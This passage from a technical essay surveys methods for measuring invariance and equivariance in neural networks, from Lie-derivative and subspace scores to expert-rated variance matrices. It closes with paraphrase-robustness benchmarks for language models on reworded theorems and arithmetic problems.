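| Latent, cosine similarity divided by M | Ordinary |
| Latent, cosine similarity, undivided | Equivariant |

Euclidean distance is straight-line distance. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two points from zero, and is 1 if the directions match. Kvinge and colleagues suggest two explanations for the reversal. The first is that the equivariant design constrains the exact values of a representation, including its length, which cosine similarity ignores. The second is that the equivariant networks may gather each orbit more tightly, while the ordinary ones are better at spreading different pictures apart. The undivided result supports the second explanation.

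Suppose, for illustration, that an equivariant network has an average similarity of 0.95 within orbits and 0.50 between pictures, and an ordinary network has 0.90 and 0.30. The equivariant network has the higher similarity within orbits, but dividing by the similarity between pictures gives it a ratio of 1.9 and the ordinary network 3.0, so the ordinary network ranks as more invariant. Subtracting each similarity from 1 turns it into a distance, and the ratios become 0.05/0.50 = 0.10 and 0.10/0.70 = 0.14. A lower ratio now means more invariance, so the equivariant network ranks higher. The reversal could therefore depend on dividing similarities instead of distances, and not only on how the networks work.

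Motyka (2022) demonstrates another weakness of cosine similarity in *Learned equivariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Adding the same amount to every number in two lists makes them look more alike. For example, the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0, but adding 1 to each number gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), which have a similarity of 0.8. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR10, cosine-based equivariance scores for quarter turns had a correlation of 0.63 with the average size of the units' values. When Motyka instead scored equivariance with Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's average first, the figure was 0.11.

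Kvinge and colleagues also tested whether ordinary networks become invariant by learning equivariant layers, whose representations rotate with the image, and discarding the angle in a final step. Apart from a small jump at the start of training, no layer became more equivariant. The output and the representation just before the last step did become more invariant, so these networks seem to deal with rotation late. The test would miss a different kind of equivariance, in which rotating the image also moves information between channels. This would require rotated copies of filters, and Kvinge and colleagues found no sign of them in the one network design they searched.

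In another experiment, they trained four network designs to classify ships in overhead photographs. Some networks started from random weights and others from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Most objects in ImageNet usually appear the same way up, so training on them does little to make a network ignore rotation. The networks that started from random weights were more invariant by the latent measure, but the pretrained ones tended to be slightly more accurate. The difference in invariance was less clear at the softmax output.

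Representations of different sizes aren't necessarily comparable even after division, so a test of mirror images used four networks whose representations each have 2,048 numbers. SimCLR, which is trained to give similar representations to altered copies of a picture, including mirrored copies, was the most invariant under both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. DINO's ranking against the other two networks, which were trained conventionally, depended on the measure.

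### The effect of a very small turn

The methods so far require a list of transformations. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, instead measure how fast the output starts to change as a picture begins to turn. For an output that should stay the same, this rate is

Lf(x) = the limit of (f(x turned by t) − f(x)) / t as t approaches 0.

If the output should turn with the picture, they turn it back by t before subtracting. The rate is called the Lie derivative, after the mathematician Sophus Lie. To get one score, they average its squared length over the data and divide by the number of outputs:

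LEE(f) = average over x of ‖Lf(x)‖² / (number of outputs).

LEE stands for local equivariance error. Suppose a network with two labels gives "ship" 90.0% for the upright photograph and 89.8% after a turn of 0.1°, while "barge" goes from 10.0% to 10.2%. The probabilities change by −0.02 and +0.02 per degree. The error for this photograph is the average of the squares of these rates, (0.0004 + 0.0004)/2 = 0.0004. In practice, software calculates these rates directly, as it does when training a network.

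Dividing by the number of outputs makes networks with 10 labels and 1,000 labels easier to compare, but it doesn't correct for how strongly the outputs respond to pictures in general. Gruver and colleagues handle the scale of internal layers differently, by translating each layer's error into its effect on the final output:

L(network) = Σi (effect of later layers) × (error that layer i introduces).

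Shrinking one layer's values tenfold shrinks its error tenfold, but the next layer then has to multiply by ten to compensate, so the product of the error and that multiplier stays the same. With other measures, testers have to choose what to divide by at each layer. When Gruver and colleagues tried one such measure, dividing by the layer's size and dividing by its square root gave radically different results for which layers were responsible for the error.

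Errors from different layers can cancel. If one layer's error would raise the "ship" probability by 0.15 per degree and another's would lower it by 0.10, the total error is 0.05, although their magnitudes add up to 0.25. The total can therefore be low even when individual layers have large errors, which the breakdown by layer shows.

Much of the error came from aliasing. A grid of pixels can't hold detail finer than a certain size. If a layer creates finer detail or reduces the size of the grid, the detail that doesn't fit shows up as a false, coarser pattern. When the picture moves, the false pattern moves by the wrong amount, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Even simple operations on single units can cause aliasing, and it also occurs in networks designed to be unaffected by shifts.

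Gruver and colleagues measured 410 ImageNet classifiers and found that more accurate networks had lower errors for shifts, rotations and shearing. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks, which are designed to handle shifts, did so no better than vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and have no such design. Larger networks, more data and better training methods reduced the error more than a blurring step designed specifically to reduce aliasing.

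Confidence may account for part of the link with accuracy, because these outputs are probabilities. With two labels, a given drift in the raw scores changes the probability in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 90% confidence and about 0.01 at 99%, so the same drift produces a lower error in the more confident network. But Gruver and colleagues found a similar link with accuracy when they counted only the labels that changed after shifts of 10 pixels, so confidence can't be the whole explanation.

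The measure is local, so it can miss failures under larger changes. If the rate is zero for every possible input, the network is invariant to turns of any size, because a large turn consists of many small ones. But testers calculate the rate only at the pictures they have, so a network that is perfectly steady up to 10° and fails at 11° gets an error of zero on upright photographs. Gruver and colleagues accept this partly because invariance to very large changes, such as moving a picture by three quarters of its width, isn't always desirable. The method also requires arbitrarily small changes, so it can't be used for swapping backgrounds or words.

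*Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025) applies local equivariance error outside image recognition, using metrics based on it to test how well networks handle signals recorded at different sampling rates.

### Has the information gone or only moved?

When a representation changes as the picture shifts, the network may have lost information about the picture, or it may hold the same information in another place. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, propose two scores to tell these apart. The name stands for Subspace-based Equivariance and Invariance Scores. The calculation has four steps:

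1. Run a batch of pictures and their transformed copies through the network, and record the output of one layer. In a convolutional network this is a stack of grids called channels.
2. Arrange each of the two results as a table, with one row per grid position and one column for each combination of picture and channel.
3. Compress each table by keeping only the main patterns, enough to explain 99% of the variance.
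4. Find a weighted combination of the first table and a weighted combination of the second that are as strongly correlated as possible. Then find the next-best pair, and so on. Statisticians call this canonical correlation analysis.

For pair i, let wi and vi be the two sets of weights and ρi the correlation. With r pairs, the scores are

S_equiv = (1/r) Σi ρi

S_inv = (1/r) Σi ρi |cos(wi, vi)|.

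If shifting a picture moves everything in the representation one position to the right, the information is still there, so the correlations and the equivariance score are high. But the matching weights belong to different positions, so their cosine and the invariance score are low. The tester doesn't need to specify how the representation should move.

Correlations and cosines both divide by the lengths of the lists they compare, so the representation's scale doesn't affect either score. If a transformation doubled every number in the representation, both scores would be 1, even though the representation had changed and the label might change with it. The invariance score therefore measures whether information stays in the same positions, which is a weaker condition than f(gx) = f(x). The printed formula also compares weights from the compressed tables, and each table can have its own compression,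 so a tester would have to convert the weights back before comparing actual grid positions.

Lin and colleagues checked the invariance and equivariance scores in cases where they knew the answer. They took one layer's output for handwritten digits and transformed it directly. With no transformation, both scores were close to 1. After shifts, rotations, changes of size and a mixture of all three, equivariance stayed above 0.85 but invariance dropped sharply. Unrelated random data scored close to 0 on both.

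They then measured a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, under rotations of up to 15° combined with small shifts and changes of size. Equivariance was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while invariance rose from about 0.11 to about 0.34 in the deepest layers. Both scores settled within the first 10 of 200 passes through the training data. The pattern fits the usual view that early layers encode position and later layers increasingly discard it.

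In a separate comparison, training on transformed copies of the pictures raised the deepest layer's invariance score from about 0.28 to 0.41 and its equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62. A network can apparently improve on both scores at once, although one might have expected a trade-off.

Among networks trained on ImageNet, the final invariance score was 0.28 for EfficientNet-B0 and 0.14 for ResNet-101, both convolutional. For a vision transformer, it stayed between about 0.03 and 0.06 at most depths. This doesn't conflict with Gruver and colleagues' finding that transformers were as steady as convolutional networks of equal accuracy. Lin and colleagues measure the representations of the patches and leave out the class token, a separate list of numbers from which this kind of transformer normally computes its label. The patch representations can depend on where things are in the image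 even when the class token doesn't.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the scores detect only linear relationships and are less meaningful for networks whose units don't correspond to positions in the image.

### Invariance through insensitivity

A useful test of these measures is how they score a network that computes the same numbers for every input.

| Measure | What it divides by | Score for constant numbers |
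|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | Firing rate on random inputs | 1 out of 100 |
| Quiroga and colleagues | Variance between pictures | 1, by convention |
| Kvinge and colleagues, latent | Average distance between pictures | Undefined |
| Kvinge and colleagues, softmax | Nothing further | 0 (perfect) |
| Gruver and colleagues | Number of outputs | 0 (perfect) |
| Lin and colleagues | Lengths of the compared lists | 1 (perfect) |

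The measures that compare a transformation's effect with the differences between pictures don't give a constant network a good score, but the other three do. Lin and colleagues' two scores are both 1 for such a network, because its tables for the original and transformed pictures are identical and their values still vary between channels. Real networks are never completely constant, but some are nearly so.

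Kvinge and colleagues found such a case when they compared untrained convolutional networks, ordinary ones trained on digits, and equivariant ones trained on digits. They tested the networks on unfamiliar pictures, including blurred, noisy and inverted digits, characters from other alphabets, and grey versions of CIFAR10 photographs. At the softmax output, the untrained networks were by far the most invariant, followed by the equivariant networks and then the ordinary trained ones. In latent space, measured with Euclidean distance, the equivariant networks were the most invariant, the ordinary trained ones were close behind, and the untrained ones were by far the least invariant.

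Untrained networks probably seem more invariant on the softmax measure because they give almost the same probabilities for every picture, so rotation can't change them much. Their representations also differ little between pictures, but the latent measure divides the effect of rotation by that small difference, which makes the effect look large. Dividing the softmax measure by the average divergence between different pictures would probably remove much of the untrained networks' advantage.

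Training can also produce insensitivity. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, compared three ways of making a small network invariant to quarter turns of handwritten digits: building invariance into its first layer, training on rotated copies, and training on rotated copies with an extra penalty. The penalty is half the squared distance between the raw scores (the numbers that the softmax turns into probabilities) for a picture and its rotated copy.

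| Method | Accuracy | Change in raw scores | Change in probabilities | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built in | 94.6% | 0.00 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Rotated copies | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| Copies and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.0 | 0.95 |

The last column compares which pixels most influenced the label. It is 1 if the same parts of the digit matter at every angle.

The network trained on rotated copies is nearly as accurate as the one with built-in invariance, and its probabilities change little when a digit is rotated, but internally it processes each angle differently. Its raw scores change a great deal, which can have little effect on the probabilities. With two labels, a lead of 10 points already gives the leading label a probability of 99.995%, so a lead of 20 adds almost nothing. Different parts of the digit also determine the label at different angles. In the second-to-last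 layer, rotated copies of one digit can lie far apart, though still within the region for that digit.

The penalty produced nearly perfect invariance but lowered accuracy by about six percentage points. Moskalev and colleagues explain the loss with a simple network that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. The penalty depends on W(x − gx), the difference between the outputs for x and its rotated copy gx. Training shrinks W in the direction of x − gx without strengthening it in any other direction, so the network's greatest sensitivity to any input change cannot increase. In their experiments with five-layer networks, the penalty also considerably reduced sensitivity to the small input changes that affected the output most, whether or not those changes were related to rotation. This happened even when they divided the penalty by the size of the raw scores, so correcting for scale doesn't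 prevent a network from becoming invariant by responding less to everything.

Moskalev and colleagues also gradually blended the digits with pictures of clothes and measured how much rotation changed the probabilities. Networks trained only on transformed copies quickly lost invariance, even with a slight blend, while networks with built-in invariance and those trained with the penalty remained steady. Steady outputs weren't necessarily correct, though. The networks with built-in invariance kept more of their accuracy than those trained only on copies, but for rotation the networks trained with the penalty did not.

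These were small networks without convolutional layers, tested on simple pictures, so the size of the effect may not carry over to modern classifiers. Kvinge and colleagues found a weaker effect in convolutional networks, whose internal representations kept much of their learned invariance on unfamiliar pictures. On those pictures, the convolutional networks' outputs were less invariant than those of equivariant networks, which agrees with Moskalev and colleagues. Among the ImageNet classifiers that Gruver and colleagues measured, the error was higher on test pictures than on training pictures, and higher again on tissue slides and eye scans. The gap was similar for convolutional networks and transformers. Anyone who plans to use an ImageNet network on tissue slides therefore needs to measure its invariance on tissue slides, because a score from ordinary photographs is likely to be too favourable.

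## Can expert judgement replace a formula?

Each measure so far uses a rule that somebody chose to turn a network's behaviour into a number. In 2021, Liao and colleagues tried to avoid choosing such a rule. They plotted the behaviour, asked specialists whether the network looked invariant, and trained a program to predict the specialists' answers.

### Drawing a network's behaviour

They call the picture a variance matrix. To make one for rotation, a tester does the following:

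1. Choose 31 rotations, from -15° to 15° in steps of 1°.
2. Run every test picture through the network at all 31 angles and record one signal each time, such as the network's confidence.
3. For each pair of angles, subtract one signal from the other, separately for each picture.
4. Square the differences, average them over the pictures, and take the square root.
5. Write the result for angles i and j in row i and column j of a grid, and colour the grid from dark blue for small values to yellow for large ones.

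In symbols, each cell is

δij = √(average over x of [c(ti(x)) − c(tj(x))]²),

where c is the confidence and ti is the rotation by angle i. Suppose a network's confidence on three photographs is 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 at 0°, and 0.80, 0.80 and 0.50 at 10°. The differences are 0.10, 0 and 0.20, so the cell for 0° and 10° is about 0.13.

The grid has 961 cells. Those on the diagonal are zero because they compare an angle with itself, and the two halves on either side mirror each other, which leaves 465 different comparisons. Every angle is compared with every other, so no picture has to serve as the original.

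Liao and colleagues describe several patterns:

- **Gradual:** the grid is dark along the diagonal and brightens towards the corners where -15° meets 15°. This is what one would expect, since pictures at distant angles differ more.
- **Lopsided:** one side of zero is brighter than the other, so positive and negative changes affect the network differently. One of their brightness matrices has this pattern.
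- **Dotted:** the upright picture differs more from both extremes than the extremes differ from each other. Perhaps this happens because both tilted pictures have missing corners and estimated pixels, while the upright one has neither.
- **Abrupt:** a sudden stripe suggests that one particular angle upsets the network, or that it can't handle certain inputs.

A few outliers can also cause an abrupt pattern. In one network, a few test pictures produced extreme internal values, and squaring the differences gave those pictures a large influence. The network had labelled all of them correctly, but the matrix became smooth when Liao and colleagues removed them.

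The confidence matrix misses a change in the network's label if the confidence stays the same. If a network outputs "ship" with 90% confidence at 0° and "barge" with 90% confidence at 10°, the difference in the matrix is zero. Liao and colleagues also made four matrices from the largest and average values in each of the last two convolutional layers, for a total of five per network. These can miss changes too, because activity can move from one unit to another without changing the largest or the average value.

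Their main evidence against single scores is a set of twelve networks with nearly the same robust accuracy, about 66.5% ± 1.5%, under rotations of up to 15°. The networks' matrices are visibly different, so the score evidently leaves something out. But the missing information may not be about invariance, because some of the matrices describe internal layers, which can vary without affecting the label.

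### Three raters and a majority vote

Liao and colleagues hired three machine learning specialists, each with at least seven years' experience, to label networks as invariant or not, and used the majority's label for each network. They call the result a "pseudo ground truth" and say it isn't an actual ground truth, because levels of invariance have no standard definition.

The raters saw the matrices, the settings used in training, and curves of the network's error during training. A network generally counted as invariant if it met four conditions:

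- Its training pictures varied over at least the range under test.
- Its error curves showed no obvious sign that it had learned too little or had memorised its training pictures.
- Its matrices looked normal.
- Nothing had happened in training to cast doubt on its invariance, such as random labels on half the pictures.

Only the third condition concerns how the network responds to rotation. A network with rotation invariance built in doesn't need rotated training pictures, so it could satisfy the definition of invariance perfectly and still fail the first condition.

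The table shows five of the twelve networks. The third column is based on the average squared value in the confidence matrix, and a lower figure means steadier confidence.

| Network | Robust accuracy | Variation in confidence | Rotations in training | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 67.7% | 0.007 | Up to 10° | Not invariant |
| 85 | 65.3% | 0.008 | Up to 5° | Not invariant |
| 96 | 65.5% | 0.011 | Up to 90° | Invariant |
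| 2 | 68.0% | 0.013 | Up to 45° | Invariant |
| 8 | 67.6% | 0.014 | Up to 20° | Invariant |

Networks 17 and 85 have the steadiest confidence of the twelve networks, yet the raters labelled them not invariant. Both were trained on too narrow a range of rotations. They also had more uneven matrices in an internal layer than any network labelled invariant, so we can't tell which of these two facts decided the raters' labels.

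There is a good argument for letting raters see the training records. Liao and colleagues deliberately trained some networks on part of the test set. Such a network may be steady on pictures it has seen but not on new ones, and no score computed from the test set would show this.

### How well the raters agreed

Two people who label networks at random will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

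κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes kappa as the proportion of agreement after removing chance agreement. For two raters, kappa is (Po − Pe)/(1 − Pe), where Po is the share of networks on which they agree and Pe is the share expected by chance. If each rater calls half the networks invariant, chance agreement is 50%. If they agree on 90% of the networks, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

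For the three pairs of raters, kappa was 0.76, 0.80 and 0.82. Fleiss' kappa, which covers all three raters at once, was 0.79. On a widely used scale, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement and higher values as "almost perfect". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* applies this scale to doctors reading scans, but calls the scale's categories arbitrary.

Kappa also depends on how chance agreement is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* gives several definitions, including one in which each rater tosses a fair coin and one in which each tosses a coin weighted by how often that rater uses each label. If two raters each call 80% of networks not invariant and agree on 90% of them, kappa is 0.80 with the fair coins and 0.69 with the weighted coins.

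Each rater agreed even more closely with the majority, with a kappa of 0.87 to 0.93, but these values are inflated because the majority includes the rater's own vote.

High agreement shows that the labels are reliable, meaning that another similar rater would probably give the same ones, but it doesn't show that they are correct. If the raters had been told to label every even-numbered network as invariant, kappa would have been 1. Liao's comparison of ways to choose backgrounds is a less artificial example, because the least varied test pictures produced the highest agreement.

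### Training a program to copy the raters

Specialists are too expensive to consult about every new network, so Liao and colleagues trained programs, which they call assessors, to predict the majority label. Of the 600 networks they built for this, 450 had a standard design called VGG13 and classified CIFAR10 pictures, and 150 had a smaller design and classified MNIST digits. The networks differed in how long they had trained, how fast they learned, and which variations they had seen. Some had trained on noise or wrong labels.

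An assessor receives 16 features of each matrix, or 80 per network, rather than the matrices themselves. They include the average value, the share of cells above 0.15, and how steeply the values rise. The asymmetry feature compares, for example, the cell for 0° and 10° with the cell for 0° and -10°. The discontinuity feature measures how much values vary among cells with the same gap between angles.

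The best assessor was a random forest, which outputs the most common label from a collection of decision trees. Each tree reaches its label through a series of tests on the features, such as whether the asymmetry is above 0.02. For comparison, Liao and colleagues used an all-or-nothing score, in which a failure at any angle counts as a failure for the whole picture, and called a network invariant if its score was above a threshold. They chose the threshold that worked best on the training networks.

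Each of the four tasks used 150 networks, with 50 held out for testing at a time. The table shows how often each method gave the same label as most raters.

| Task | Score with threshold | Linear regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, CIFAR10 | 76.7% | 75.5% | 91.3% |
| Rotation, MNIST | 83.3% | 68.3% | 87.7% |
| Brightness, CIFAR10 | 79.3% | 72.7% | 91.4% |
| Size, CIFAR10 | 78.7% | 78.8% | 94.7% |

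On the CIFAR10 tasks, the forest's advantage over the score is 12 to 16 percentage points. On MNIST it is only about 4 points, or six or seven networks out of 150. A single decision tree did slightly worse than the score on MNIST. Liao and colleagues don't know whether the network design, the digits, or the training of the assessors is what caused the difference.

Linear regression had the same 80 features as the forest but usually did worse than the single score. It had only about 100 networks to learn from, very few for 80 features, so it probably fitted chance patterns in the training set. On all 450 VGG13 networks, it reached 91% to 96%, compared with 92% to 93% for the score and 97% to 99% for the forest. Those figures are harder to interpret because most of the 450 networks were not invariant, so a program that always answered "not invariant" would also do well.

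The results don't depend on a particular set of test pictures. When Liao and colleagues used half the pictures for the training networks and the other half for the test networks, the forest's accuracy hardly changed.

The comparison still isn't quite even, because the forest combines 80 numbers from three places in the network, while the measure it is compared with is one number from the output. Nobody trained a forest on several ordinary scores, such as the agreement rate and some of the internal measures, to see whether the matrices were needed. A trained forest is also a formula, since it turns 80 numbers into a label by fixed rules, though those rules come from fitting the raters' opinions.

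### What the assessor's accuracy measures

If some teachers grade essays mostly by length, a program that counts words will predict their grades very well, but that doesn't show whether long essays are better. The assessor has a similar problem, because its features come from the same matrices that the raters looked at when they chose the labels. An accuracy of 91% means that it imitates the raters well, not that it detects invariance 91% of the time.

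Medical researchers call this problem incorporation bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that a test looks more accurate than it is when its result forms part of the diagnosis used to check it. A review of traditional Chinese medicine, *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation*, found that studies had compared the tongue's appearance with diagnoses that were, or might have been, partly based on the tongue. It concludes that no statistical adjustment can restore independence between the two.

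The evaluation isn't entirely circular, because the raters also used training records that the assessor never receives. Part of the assessor's success may therefore come from recognising the effects of poor training in the matrices. That would be a real discovery about the networks, but the labels mix evidence from the matrices with evidence from the training records, and the accuracy figures can't separate the two.

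Using experts as the standard can be reasonable. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) notes that most medical conditions have no single error-free test and reviews studies that relied on panels instead. But a patient either has a blood clot or doesn't, and a later operation may prove the panel wrong. Nothing could prove the three raters wrong about a partly invariant network until someone defined what they were judging.

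Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018) warn in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)* that forcing an expert panel to make yes-or-no decisions hides its uncertainty and can bias the estimated accuracy of a test.

In their 2022 paper on backgrounds, Liao, Zhang and Chen let raters grade a network as borderline, as well as invariant or not invariant. According to Liao's thesis, 62 of the 250 networks were graded invariant, 70 borderline and 118 not invariant, and the raters said they were less confident about the borderline cases. Raters agreed less than for rotation, with a kappa of 0.59 to 0.65 between pairs. A random forest matched the majority grade on 79.7% of networks, while a threshold on worst-case accuracy matched it on 64.4%.

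Liao then found that the most important features in one of these forests were the average of the output matrix and the share of its cells above a threshold. Both come from simple formulas, so the elaborate patterns may add less to the assessor's decisions than the pictures suggest.

### Comparing sparse layers

A later method uses neither the confidence signal nor the training records. Liao and Cheung (2022), in *Automated Invariance Testing for Machine Learning Models Using Sparse Linear Layers*, keep a network's final representation fixed and train new last layers on top of it. One layer learns from pictures rotated by -15°, another from pictures rotated by -14°, and so on. If rotation doesn't affect the representation, the layers should be similar.

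Ordinary last layers are hard to compare, because repeated training gives different weights and most of the weights matter. Liao and Cheung therefore use sparse layers, in which most weights are zero. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, had already used such layers to make networks easier to debug. Training minimises

prediction error + λ[(1 − α)‖θ‖²/2 + α‖θ‖₁],

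where θ stands for the weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares and ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of their sizes. As long as α is above 0, raising λ pushes more weights to exactly zero. Liao and Cheung train a series of layers with different values of λ at each angle, measure how far apart the series for each pair of angles are, and put the distances in a matrix.

An exactly invariant representation gives a matrix of zeros, since every layer then learns from identical numbers. But a matrix of zeros doesn't prove exact invariance, because parts of the representation that the sparse layers don't use can still change with rotation.

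The method also includes a check called associativity. The tester trains one layer on pictures at all the angles together, then compares it with a layer made by merging the layers trained on each angle separately, keeping the largest value of each weight. If the representation is exactly invariant, the two layers are the same.

Two specialists used the method to judge the 600 networks, this time without the training records. When they looked only at a few random examples, their kappa was 0.195. It rose to 0.683 with the matrices and sparse layers, and to 0.708 when they also had the associativity score.

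This is a large gain over looking at a few pictures, but it doesn't justify replacing a formula with specialists. Two people who apply the same formula and threshold to the same test results always agree, so their kappa is 1. The specialists would have to judge better than the formula, and their agreement can't show that they do.

### Should the label depend on the use?

Liao and colleagues hold that a network's rating shouldn't depend on its application. That can work for a measurement, but a yes-or-no label requires someone to decide how much variation is acceptable and over what range.

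For rotation, the raters' range was 15° either way. Network 17 was trained on rotations of up to 10° and might suit a user whose pictures never tilt further, but its label is "not invariant". The matrix is more useful to this user, who can look only at the middle 21 by 21 cells.

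## How is invariance to rewording measured in language models?

The user of an image classifier can specify in degrees the range of tilt that matters, but rewording has no such scale. A tester can't define exactly when two questions mean the same thing, can't list all the ways of asking one, and has no agreed way to score a model that answers some of them differently. Language models also answer in text, which somebody has to interpret, and they usually generate it partly at random, so the answer can change even when the question stays the same.

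Invariance tests for language software go back to CheckList, a testing method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020. The tester makes a change to the input that shouldn't affect the output and counts a failure if the output changes. For example, a program that detects complaints to an airline should give the same result whether the message mentions Chicago or Dallas. Swapping the cities changes the message's meaning but not its correct label, whereas rewording is supposed to preserve both.

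### What belongs in a paraphrase set?

A paraphrase set is the similar set for wording: a question, together with other questions that mean the same. Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, define the set for a question p as

P = {p′ : Sim(p, p′) > τ and I(p′) = I(p)},

where Sim is a similarity score, τ is a threshold, and I is what the person asking wants to know. Software can compute the similarity score. The second condition does most of the work, and nobody has a formula for it.

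Razavi and colleagues had two language models write nine variants of each of 11,469 quiz questions, and filtered out variants that didn't meet their criteria. One original question asks in which city the Blue and White Niles meet, and one variant asks for the "geographical location" instead. Llama 3.1 answered the variant with "Sudan's confluence", which counts as a failure because the expected answer is Khartoum. But the variant no longer asks for a city, so the vaguer answer is at least partly due to the change in the question.

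A language model told to reword a sentence without changing its meaning may still change it, and checking whether it did requires another judgement about meaning. Rotating a picture by 10° avoids this problem because the software sets the angle exactly.

Mathematics should be the easiest case because its statements are precise. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) used 103 theorems from Mathlib, a library whose statements have passed the proof checker Lean. GPT-4o reworded each theorem in up to eight ways, which gave 657 rewordings, or 760 items including the originals. Nine models answered TRUE or FALSE to each item.

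Lean had verified the original theorems but not the rewordings. For those, Thomas and Thomas relied on algebra software, fixed templates and reading by hand, depending on the kind of rewording. The table shows how often four of the models failed on each kind, averaged over the first 50 theorems.

| What changes | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Connective | "if and only if" becomes "exactly when" | 22.2% |
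| Definition | "prime" becomes "has exactly two positive divisors" | 8.7% |
| Order of comparison | √x ≥ 0 becomes 0 ≤ √x | 8.3% |
| Mathematical register | the same fact in other technical terms | 7.3% |
| Vocabulary | a word becomes its synonym | 5.3% |
| Active or passive | "n divides 0" becomes "0 is divisible by n" | 5.2% |
| Quantifier | "every number" becomes "any number" | 4.0% |
| Notation | n mod n becomes n % n | 4.0% |

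In the square root example, the correct answer depends on convention. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered TRUE when asked whether √x ≥ 0 for every real number x, and FALSE when the inequality was written as 0 ≤ √x. These answers are inconsistent, but it's less clear which is wrong. Mathlib defines the square root of a negative number as 0, which makes the statement true for every real number. In school mathematics, −4 has no real square root, so a model could reasonably answer FALSE to both versions. Thomas and Thomas would count both of those answers as wrong, although the model is invariant to the rewording.

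Using provable equivalence to define paraphrases can also make the set too wide. Any two theorems in Mathlib are provably equivalent because each can be proved on its own, so "2 + 2 = 4" is equivalent to a deep result about primes, though nobody would call one a paraphrase of the other. Restricting the rewordings to eight kinds avoids this, but what belongs in the set then depends on which kinds are listed.

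The list of changes tested also affects which model looks best. None of the nine models matched or beat all the others on every kind of change. On the first 50 theorems, Claude Sonnet failed 16.7% of the changes in comparison order and GPT-4o failed none, while on definitions GPT-4o failed 10.0% and Claude Sonnet 6.0%. Some of these differences come from very few answers. On all 103 theorems, Claude Sonnet's failure rate for comparison order was 8.3%, probably 2 of 24 items.

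### Using models to find faulty paraphrases

One of the theorems says that if a number divides both m and n, it also divides m + n. GPT-4o reworded this to say that a number divides a sum "exactly when" it divides each part. The reworded claim is false, because 3 divides 4 + 2 but not 4. The test marked a model wrong if it correctly answered FALSE.

Thomas and Thomas propose finding faulty rewordings by comparing models. Their audit flags a rewording if at least six of nine models, or three of four in a smaller panel, answer the original correctly but fail the reworded version. They call this cross-model unanimity, although not every model has to fail. They reason that so many models are unlikely to fail the same rewording unless something is wrong with it. An audit costs less than $10.

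Two people also read 30 items, including 15 with changed connectives. Seven of those 15 were faulty, and the audit had flagged all seven. Removing them cut the failure rate for connectives from 22.2% to 11%. The two readers' agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.47, and they settled their disagreements by discussion. So even for short mathematical statements, people don't always agree on whether two sentences say the same thing.

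The audit flagged 4 of 129 groups in MathCheck, a published benchmark that includes reworded arithmetic problems. Each group consists of a problem and its rewording. The table shows how many groups each model got right with and without the flagged ones.

| Model | All 129 groups | Without the 4 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 123 (95.3%) | 123 (98.4%) |
| GPT-4o | 122 (94.6%) | 119 (95.2%) |
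| Claude Haiku | 121 (93.8%) | 121 (96.8%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 120 (93.0%) | 120 (96.0%) |

GPT-4o falls from second place to fourth, but the models had been only one group apart, so almost any change could have reordered them. Whether the flagged rewordings were faulty matters more than the change in ranking.

At least two of them may not have been. In one, the original problem gives a time of 0.5 hours a day and the rewording gives 30 minutes. All four models multiplied by 30 without converting to hours and got 2,100 instead of 35. The two times are equal, so this looks like a mistake the models share. In the other, a wordier version led three models to give the total length of a throw instead of how far it went beyond a certain range. GPT-4o gave the right answer.

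Thomas and Thomas conclude that faulty items had inflated GPT-4o's score. If the items were sound, though, the audit wrongly discounted correct answers that GPT-4o gave where the others were wrong.

They also checked 40 of the groups by hand and found four faulty rewordings, none of which the audit had flagged. One had changed "four times as old as" to "four times more than", which strictly means five times. The models still gave the expected answer, presumably because they interpreted the phrase as most people do. The audit misses faulty rewordings that don't change the models' answers.

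The audit can therefore discard genuine failures, because models may agree either when a question is bad or when they share a weakness, and models trained on similar text are likely to share weaknesses. In a separate set of false statements, several models accepted the claim that two sets A and B are equal whenever A ∩ B = A, which fails when A is a smaller set inside B. Thomas and Thomas describe this as a shared error that cross-model unanimity can detect, but unanimity alone doesn't distinguish such an error from a bad question.

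The audit did well in a small controlled test for which the researchers wrote the faults themselves. It flagged all eight rewordings that changed a statement's truth value and none of the correct ones. This makes it a low-effort way to choose which items a person should read, but deleting the flagged items without reading them is much harder to justify.

### Getting every wording right

The main score in *FormInv* is the semantic consistency rate, the share of theorems that a model answers correctly in every wording. This is robust accuracy applied to paraphrases. On the first 50 theorems, this rate ranged from 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 82% for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o, while ordinary accuracy ranged only from 86.0% to 96.4%.

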